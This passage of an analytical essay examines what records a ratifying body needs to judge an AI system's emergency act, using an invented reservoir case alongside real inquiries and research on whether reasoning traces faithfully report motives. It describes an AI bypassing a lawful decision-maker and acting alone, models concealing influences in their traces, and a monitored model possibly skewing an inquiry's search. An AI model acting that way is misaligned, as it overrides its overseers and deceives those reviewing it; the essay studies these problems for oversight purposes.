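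Late entries need two times, one for when the event happened and one for when the recorder received it. Suppose the network fails at 01:30 and the entries for the following hour reach the outside at 02:45. No outsider holds a fingerprint from that hour, so the operator could have rebuilt those entries in the meantime. The ratifying body can still use them, but it should first check them against river gauges and telephone records. The order of events may also be in doubt. If a revised forecast put the risk at only 5%, the body would need to know whether the model received it before or after the gates opened.

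Staff may switch logging off for innocent reasons, such as freeing up bandwidth on a weak connection. The log should show who did so and when. A short entry every minute confirming that the recorder is running would show how long logging was off. It would also reveal if someone had removed the end of the log, provided that outsiders knew to expect the entries. The AI administrator should not be able to turn the recorder off.

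If the whole log is lost, investigators can recover only fragments. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical signals in the text of each agent in a group, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It cannot restore records that nobody saved, such as a contact list. In the main tests, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy in identifying agents was only 22% to 24%, compared with about 4% at best for other methods.

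### The Horizon convictions

A log can be intact and complete and still be wrong. Faults in Horizon, the accounting software used in British Post Office branches, made money appear to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from a faulty computer system. The government's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledges the wrongful conviction of hundreds of innocent people. A hash chain would not have helped them, because it would have preserved the false balances.

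A change in the law of England and Wales had made computer evidence harder to challenge. Section 69 of a 1984 act had barred such evidence unless the prosecution could show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, as the Post Office wanted, and the repeal took effect in 2000. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

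It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that nobody seems to have cited the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. But it also reports the view that the presumption reversed the burden of proof in practice, because defendants had to find a fault in a system that had appeared to work.

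Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the government asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, in an amendment printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her amendment would again have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Ministers planned to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. In the debate on 10 March, Lord Arbuthnot complained that this would leave the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system behind it. Other countries are stricter. According to a minister's letter described in that debate, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and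 Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence as part of the reform. Ministers were to discuss the draft with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Committee members had also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked.

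That concern is reasonable for criminal courts, which see computer output in many routine cases. It matters much less to a ratifying body that is judging a single act in which people died. The body can have engineers test the forecast feed, the clocks, the gate sensors and the logging software, and it should presume nothing about any of them. Suppose a fault in the feed had turned a 2% forecast into 20%. The system might still have honestly believed in the danger, but the finding that the danger was real could not be upheld.

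### European logging law

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties that could apply to an AI administrator, but most are not yet in force. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

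Mahale points out that the act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of Annex III system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Article 12 ties logging to general purposes, including detecting risks and monitoring the system after its release. An operator might serve those purposes with a log that omits the text sent to the model, and then no one could settle the question about the deputy's number. European standards bodies are drafting a logging standard that may fill the gap, although the European Commission has asked them only for specifications covering the elements of Article 12.

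Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the start of these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems connected with products covered by Annex I, they now begin on 2 August 2028. If a high-risk system intended for public authorities is already in service when the duties begin, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly in the meantime.

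Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 has given anyone seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale observes that for about 16 months this right exists without any duty to keep the logs that could support an explanation. Even after that, the right does not cover how the system produced its output.

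The families in the invented reservoir case would probably have no right under Article 86, which covers only systems listed in Annex III and excludes the critical infrastructure in point 2 of that list. If flood control counts as part of the water supply, the exclusion applies. Otherwise, the system may fall outside Annex III altogether.

Article 2(3) also excludes from the act any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the 2026 regulation did not change this. The exclusion covers many of the emergencies Gross had in mind, since governments are most likely to use such systems in war and rebellion. A ratifying body that had to judge one of these systems would depend on national law for the logs.

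Article 73(6), which is already in force, requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate it. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes before it has informed the authorities. This partly protects the model version that engineers would need for a replay.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before an inquiry has begun. The act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so the description of how the reservoir system worked could outlast the record of what it did by more than nine years. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints for much longer than the logs themselves, since they take up little space. A fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the log from it. Whoever expects a ratifying body to sit should, within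 days of the emergency action, order the operator and the provider to preserve everything.

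## Who decides what the ratifying body sees

An order to preserve the records doesn't change who holds them. In the invented reservoir case, the ministry that runs the dam would hold the action log, and the company that built the model might hold the only full copy of the reasoning trace. Either could mislead the ratifying body through selective disclosure, which means showing it only part of a genuine record. Every page the body received would still pass an integrity check, because none would be forged.

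### An excerpt that starts at 01:50

Suppose the second call to the minister went unanswered at 01:15. At 01:20 the system wrote that the deputy could also sign, but would probably insist on waiting for the next forecast at 03:00. It made no more calls. From 01:50 its reasoning covered only the 500 people downstream, how far to open the gates, and the lack of any lawful option. The ministry sends parliament the log and the trace from 01:50 to 02:10 and calls them the record of the decision.

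Members who read only those twenty minutes might well find that no lawful alternative remained, or that the system overlooked the deputy under pressure, and approve the act. The 01:20 passage would undermine both findings by showing that the system knew of a lawful route, had 50 minutes to try it, and avoided it because the deputy might have refused. Parliament would then have good reason to condemn the act, but the system's purpose would still be uncertain, since a system trying to save 500 people might also avoid asking someone likely to refuse.

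A hash chain would not reveal what the ministry left out. In the three-entry toy chain, the ministry could hand over only the last entry and the fingerprint before it, 45. From these, an auditor would calculate 40, which matches the number the clerk of the parliament holds, but would learn nothing about the forecast or the calls.

An excerpt can also be unfair to the system. Suppose that at 01:40 the system found a roster showing the deputy on a flight until 04:00. A ministry that wanted to blame the company could release the 01:20 passage and end the excerpt at 01:30, leaving out the roster.

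### Who gains from a partial record

The ministry bought the system and approved its instructions, and its minister did not answer the phone, so it gains from any excerpt that makes the act look unavoidable. It can also withhold records by claiming that flood defences are a security matter, or redact officials' messages as private. The company wants to keep selling the model, so it benefits from releasing only a summary of the trace, which hides techniques that rivals could copy and can leave out an awkward line about the cost of repairs. Both the ministry and the company save money by deleting records early, and both can make a damaging passage hard to find by handing over too much material, since a log that records a single river gauge every second grows by 86,400 lines a day.

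The company would like to show that the ministry told the model to protect the dam, while the ministry would like to show that the company trained it to do so. This conflict over blame helps the ratifying body, which can ask each for its own copy of the logs and compare the two.

A summary can mislead even if every word in it is true. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which added that the company might plausibly have passed that factor overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic chose its wording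 because it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Summaries also contain plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence.

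The AI system itself may also influence what the ratifying body reads. A ministry or parliament with a million pages to review would probably search them with an AI model, possibly the one under investigation. That model could favour passages that justify its conduct, or it could repeat its original error. If it treated the deputy as unimportant on the night, it may also give the passage about the deputy a low rank in the search. A model from another developer is a safer choice. The body can also test the search by planting, say, 20 passages that it knows to be relevant and counting how many the search returns.

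### The CIA tapes and the Covid-19 messages

In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes, most of which showed Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it had interrogated at a secret site in 2002. Jose Rodriguez, the head of its clandestine service, gave the order while a senator was pressing for an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. Rodriguez said he wanted to protect the officers on the tapes. According to an internal email, he also thought the tapes would make the agency look terrible if people saw them out of context.

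The press revealed the destruction of the tapes in December 2007. The CIA's director then told the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables from the site were an adequate record, and let the committee's staff read them. The staff found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the agency had told the committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study, and it published a redacted summary in December 2014. A federal prosecutor who investigated the destruction decided in 2010 to bring no charges.

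The cables were good evidence, but they could not replace the tapes. The CIA's inspector general, whose staff had watched the tapes in 2003, found that interrogators had used a form of waterboarding different from the one the Justice Department had approved. The staff also compared the tapes with logs and cables and found that 21 hours, including two waterboarding sessions, were missing from the tapes. Each record revealed faults in the other, which is a reason to ask for the raw trace even if a careful summary exists.

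The committee's staff had to work in a CIA building on a computer network the agency had set up. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate in 2014 that millions of pages had arrived without an index. She also said that in 2010 CIA personnel had removed about 900 documents or pages that the staff already had access to.

Baroness Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had stronger legal powers. In April 2023 she used the Inquiries Act 2005 to demand the unredacted WhatsApp messages of former prime minister Boris Johnson and an adviser, along with Johnson's diaries and notebooks. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, refused to supply material it considered "unambiguously irrelevant" and on 1 June asked the High Court to quash the demand. Its privacy concern was fair, but Hallett had already noted that its early redactions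 covered plainly relevant discussions of how the police enforced Covid rules at protests after the murder of Sarah Everard. The Cabinet Office had since restored those passages.

The court ruled against the Cabinet Office on 6 July. It held that a demand could be lawful even if it covered some irrelevant documents, and that the chair could examine disputed ones and return those she agreed were irrelevant. The ruling could not recover the roughly 5,000 messages from the first half of 2020 that were missing from Johnson's phone. He told the inquiry that he did not know exactly why they were missing.

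### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The closest case so far to a demand for an AI administrator's records is a dispute over METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026, although Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa. Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

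METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside expert who saw that evidence might therefore have disagreed with METR, but people without access to it can't check.

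On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, or other access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, giving commercial sensitivity as the only reason for the redactions and declining to provide the report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day. He argued that a reason not to publish material does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

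The committee was in a weaker position than Hallett, who could go to court to enforce her demand. The Commons can order people to produce papers, but it has not fined anyone since 1666. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, while praising the company for allowing the study at all. Anthropic had invited METR in, and a company that expected a subpoena after every voluntary study might stop inviting assessors. That risk is a reason for caution about subpoenas after voluntary assessments, but not in an inquiry into two deaths.

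The formal terms of access do not predict how much a company will redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under stricter terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, yet the company redacted nothing. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal than the team that saw its research data.

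The redactions from METR's public report on OpenAI's GPT-5 included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, according to Sato, who worked on the evaluation. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions, and thought a company review was reasonable for a public document that was not meant as formal oversight. A ratifying body does conduct formal oversight, so it cannot accept the same arrangement.

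### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The American military had used Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Maven advised officers, so it was not an AI administrator, but anyone judging the strike needs the same kinds of records they would need to judge one.

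The Pentagon has those records. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections.

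Each party has given its own account. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some officers trusted the recommendations too much. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

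Some of these accounts are compatible. A person may have made the final decision and Maven may have worked as designed, and the school could still have reached the target list through an out-of-date entry that nobody checked. It is unclear how much Maven's recommendation influenced the officers. Maven's log could help answer that by showing what data the system received, what it recommended and how long anyone spent reviewing the result. Without the log, the public has only anonymous sources and statements from people with reputations or contracts to protect.

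### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. In the hypothetical reservoir case, the full trace might show exactly what sort of forecast makes the system open the gates, and somebody could then flood the valley by supplying a false forecast. The log would contain private telephone numbers and perhaps the names of people living in the relief area. A rival could use a large collection of raw traces to train its own model.

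All of these are better reasons for withholding material from the public than from the ratifying body. They still apply somewhat to a body with hundreds of members, any of whom might leak. Confidential disclosure is impossible if the ratifying body is an electorate of millions. In Gross's model, the public judges after full disclosure, so a smaller body may need to examine the secret evidence about some acts and report to the voters.

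### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest protection is for the body to choose what it reads. To judge a single night, it should ask for the full record, starting well before the first forecast. For the system's earlier conduct, which may fill years of logs, it can draw a random sample. If the system favoured the dam over people in 1% of 10,000 past decisions, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same sample has only a 3% chance of including a decisive passage that appears in the record of only one decision. Sampling can therefore reveal habits, but it would probably miss a single line like the one at 01:20.

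Inspectors with security clearance can read everything and report what they find, but everyone else then has to trust them. METR has done this on a small scale, for example by reviewing a version of an Anthropic report containing five passages that the public version left out (METR, 2026). *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Inspectors may also depend on the company they inspect. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access and free use of models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A ratifying body should appoint and pay its own inspectors.

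The families in the invented case would want someone on their side to read the secret evidence too. British courts sometimes appoint special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read such evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate usually cannot discuss the case with that person after reading it, so an advocate who read that the relief area was empty that night could not easily ask the families whether it was true.

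The fingerprints lodged with an outsider to guard against a rebuilt log can also help inspectors check redactions. If the operator lodges one for each numbered entry, the ratifying body can see that an entry has been blacked out, though not what it contains, and an inspector can later confirm that the text underneath is the original. The software should add a long random string to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could discover a short redacted entry, such as a telephone number, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number.

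The ratifying body needs a list of redactions with a reason for each. American courts have required something similar in freedom of information cases since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), where an appeals court told the government to itemise what it withheld and justify each item. Such lists take a lot of work, and, as METR found, a description can itself give a secret away. The body can let the operator describe the few items where that would happen to the inspectors alone. It should not accept one general reason for every redaction, because it could not then challenge them separately.

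A second institution, such as a court or a national archive, should hold a complete copy. The Senate staff might not have lost any documents in 2010 if copies had also been on a computer the CIA did not control. A second copy gives thieves another target and exposes more private data, but encryption reduces both risks, especially if the archive and a judge each hold part of the key. The ministry should write this and the other duties into its contract before the system starts work, while it can still choose another supplier.

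## How far a reasoning trace can be believed

A ratifying body that has obtained the complete trace and confirmed that nobody altered it can be sure of what the model wrote, but not that those words describe how the model reached its decision. A trace is plausible if its reasons make sense to a reader and support the decision. It is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the decision. A member of parliament can judge plausibility by reading the trace, but not faithfulness, which depends on computation that is not in the trace.

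A model's explanation of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers traced the internal computation of a small Claude model while it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with a shortcut, roughly "add something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation is plausible, since the school method does give 95, but it leaves out the shortcut.

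Many researchers overlook the difference. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning treated it as a way of explaining what a model does. Among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can check a trace directly against a model's true reasons, so researchers give the model a reason to change its answer and see whether the trace reports it. They first ask a multiple-choice question, to which the model answers, say, B. They then ask it again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model still answers B, they discard the case, because the hint changed nothing. If it switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and they check whether the trace mentions relying on it. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches where the trace mentions relying on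 the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For more troubling hints, such as an answer that came with a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out just to be brief.

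In another experiment, the team rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic's example is a medical question about what increases cancer risk, where the hint points to fish and the model argues at length for that answer. This is uncomfortably close to the rival explanation in the invented reservoir case. If training had rewarded the system for protecting the dam, it might have learned to open the gates for that reason but write about the 500 people.

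These experiments used quiz questions with artificial hints. Anthropic acknowledged that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning, so the models could use a hint without writing about it.

### Later tests and their disagreements

The 2025 scores were a poor guide to other models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave six types of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of score.

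R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the standard for counting a mention was probably looser. That standard can change scores a great deal. Young used an AI model to read the traces, as most researchers do, which gave an average score of 69.7%. A second method searched the same traces for key phrases, sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, and gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

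In August 2026 other researchers repeated the 2025 test on thirty models, including ten versions of Claude. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used the hints any more, which would have made the test useless. The researchers found that every model still followed the hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. They also could not reproduce the 2025 results for R1, which now followed wrong hints far less often and produced traces that seemed much more faithful. Part of the difference may come from which model judged the traces. Faithfulness scores from Claude 3 Opus, an older model, were close to the 2025 figure and much lower than those from Claude Opus 4.8 for the same traces. There are no verified answers to show which judge is right.

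All thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap is an artefact, because a right hint counts only if the model first got the question wrong, and the model might have got it right on a second attempt without the hint. When the researchers removed the questions that a model sometimes answered correctly unaided, the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still had a gap.

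In the quizzes, models disclosed hints least often when the hints pointed to the right answer. A model can defend a right answer on good grounds, so it can write out those grounds and leave out the hint. This makes it hard to infer the reservoir system's motive from its trace. The system could justify opening the gates without mentioning the dam's value, because a 20% chance of 500 deaths was a strong reason to open them. A hidden preference for saving the dam would have favored the same decision, and the trace might not have disclosed it.

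The researchers also had to score the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models from summaries, because the developers do not release the full traces. Those scores depend on both what the model wrote and what the summary included.

The spread of scores affects how much the ratifying body can infer when a trace doesn't give a particular reason. Suppose the body starts out thinking it equally likely that the reservoir system acted to protect the people and that it acted to protect the dam. Suppose also that a system protecting the people would never cite the dam as its reason. If a system protecting the dam would cite it 25% of the time, a trace that doesn't do so lowers the probability of the dam explanation only from 50% to 43%. If the rate is 90%, the probability falls to 9%. The body does not know which rate applies to the reservoir system, and a rate measured on quizzes may not hold in floods.

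### Information from sensors and files

In the hint tests, the hint was usually part of the user's message, but an AI administrator in an emergency gets most of its information from software tools that return forecasts, gauge readings and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where the hint appears. Their evaluation, FACE-Eval, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear.

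One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn whether the user was liberal or conservative, for example from emails or browsing history. This text was in the user's message in half of the comparison, and a tool returned the same text in the other half. The team also varied whether the model received a plain summary of the user's views or had to infer them from raw material. Among the answers that matched the user's preference, the team counted how often the trace recorded a decision to adapt the answer to that preference.

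All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came from a user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models to name the source of everything relevant narrowed the gap between tools and users in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the model left out more of what it took from users.

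Gema and colleagues then had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed the user's preference. Given one answer that did and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the trace as well as the answer helped slightly when the preference came from the user, but made no detectable difference when it came through a tool.

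The experiment dealt with personal opinions, not river levels, and gave each model only one tool result, which the researchers had set up in advance. The reservoir system would surely mention the 20% forecast in its trace, since the forecast was the subject of its task. Side information is more worrying because it might influence the decision without appearing in the trace. For example, an engineering file returned with the gauge readings might include an estimate of the cost of rebuilding the dam. The ratifying body should therefore read everything the tools returned that night, not only what the system wrote about.

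### Reasoning that has to be written down

The case for trusting traces starts from how language models compute. Most are transformers, which produce each token in a single pass up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through a token the model has written. In a long calculation where each step needs the result of the one before, the model eventually runs out of layers and has to write some intermediate results down.

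Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculated an upper limit of

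11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length log₂ T is 17, so the limit is 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 more, because the new tokens can do their work side by side but cannot extend the hidden chain by much. The result would be very different for a recurrent network, which passes its internal state directly from one token to the next. There the limit grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, and a model could do a great deal of step-by-step reasoning that nobody can read.

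Experiments support the argument. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a study in which models answered questions they could not have answered without a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it had used one. The hints in the 2025 test at Anthropic were much simpler. A model can use a note that gives the answer as C without working anything out, so the low scores in that test do not show that a model could hide a complicated plan.

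Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (2026). The paper calls reasoning traces the most informative signal now available for monitoring models. It adds that watching only a model's actions works as a baseline where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Opening a dam's gates during a flood is not obviously incriminating, so a ratifying body that ignored the trace would lose a lot of useful evidence.

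Barez and colleagues accept that traces may help models reach answers in difficult tasks, and that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. But they also cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. The extra tokens let the models do more computation without describing it. A long trace therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning written in it produced the answer.

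The argument from hard tasks is also getting weaker as models improve. Taylor and colleagues warned in May 2026 that traces were under significant pressure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and reported that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. The model can complete a much wider range of tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Press reports attributed this to a "looped" design that runs the computation through the same layers repeatedly, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Google also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still described the reasoning as legible and informative.

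UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* records disagreement among experts about whether designs that reason entirely in internal states will become the norm. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a related measure of hidden reasoning had grown only slowly in open-weight models over recent years. They want developers to report it for each model. The measure depends on the design and training method, not on how the model behaves, so a government could ask for the figure before buying a system to run its dams.

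Even with an ordinary transformer, the hard-task argument covers only part of what the reservoir system did. It takes many dependent steps to work out how far to open the gates, given the inflow, the reservoir level and the speed at which water would spread over the relief area. Deciding to open them takes few steps, because a current model can easily multiply 500 deaths by 20% and compare the result with a handful of deaths in the relief area, and preferring an intact dam takes no calculation. The argument therefore gives the ratifying body good reason to believe the hydraulic calculations in the trace, but very little reason to believe the motive stated there.

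### Omissions and invented reasons

A trace can leave out an influence without being a cover story. The influence may have nudged the reasoning at many points, making one fact slightly more likely to come up and one doubt slightly less likely. Researchers tested this on a small version of R1. They took traces that had reached a wrong answer suggested by a hint, without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences into a version of the question that contained no hint, and had the model continue from there. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The written steps had therefore helped to produce the answer, although the hint had shaped them. When the researchers showed such traces to other models, including much stronger ones, those models often failed to spot anything wrong.

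Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A network uses many factors at once, so any readable account must omit some. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test, but many of those passed other tests. In one, they made a model unlearn one written step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. In most settings, at least half of the traces they could examine this way from the two Llama models contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

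They also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for one of the models. They take this as a sign that the traces are incomplete. That inference seems weak, because 16 independent traces would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. Extra samples made little difference with two subtler types of hint.

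It matters for blame whether the system reasoned honestly with a slight tilt towards saving the dam at every step, or decided to save the dam and then composed an excuse. But even if the reasoning was honest, the ratifying body would find it almost as hard to learn why the gates opened, because it has only one trace from one night, and the influence is missing from it either way. A hidden preference can tilt a step only if the model can tell, without writing anything down, which way the step leads. That makes an elaborate hidden plan unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a simple preference for saving the dam, which would need no plan.

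### Human officials misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were laid out in a row and were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their judgments and instead offer a reason that seems likely, much as an onlooker would.

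The design is similar to the hint test's, and people did badly on it. A parliament that trusted a minister's sworn testimony but dismissed every trace because models omit hints would be applying a double standard. A ratifying body can check either the testimony or the trace against documents and the order of events, as the justices did in the census case.

The trace is better evidence than the minister's account in one respect: a model writes it before acting, and the text affects what the model does next, whereas the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting artificial thoughts into the traces of three models reliably changed their answers. When asked why their answers had changed, the models concealed the influence of the most extreme insertions more than 90% of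 the time and gave unrelated explanations.

Young found a similar difference between the trace and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. If the reservoir system sent the minister a message at 02:10 explaining its decision, the ratifying body should give that message less weight than the trace, and less weight still to anything the system writes at the inquiry.

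In another respect, the minister's account is easier to use. Members of a parliament know from their own lives what fear, ambition and fatigue do to people, and can guess which motives a minister might hide. They have no such experience of AI models, so they may read a fluent first-person trace as if a conscientious official had written it. Nothing in the research supports that reading.

### Weighing the lines of the reservoir trace

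A ratifying body should weigh each passage of a trace separately rather than accept or reject the whole, because some passages deserve more weight than others. In the invented case, the full trace contains the 01:20 passage about the deputy's power to sign and likely wish to wait, the gate calculations, and the later statement that no lawful option was left and lives were at stake.

Admissions that contradict the system's stated case deserve the most weight. The 01:20 passage is one, because it identifies a lawful option that the system later wrote did not exist. A tendency to write respectable reasons would not explain such a line. The passage does not prove that the expected refusal was why the system never called, since models often write down a consideration and then drop it. The action log strengthens the inference because it shows no later call to the deputy.

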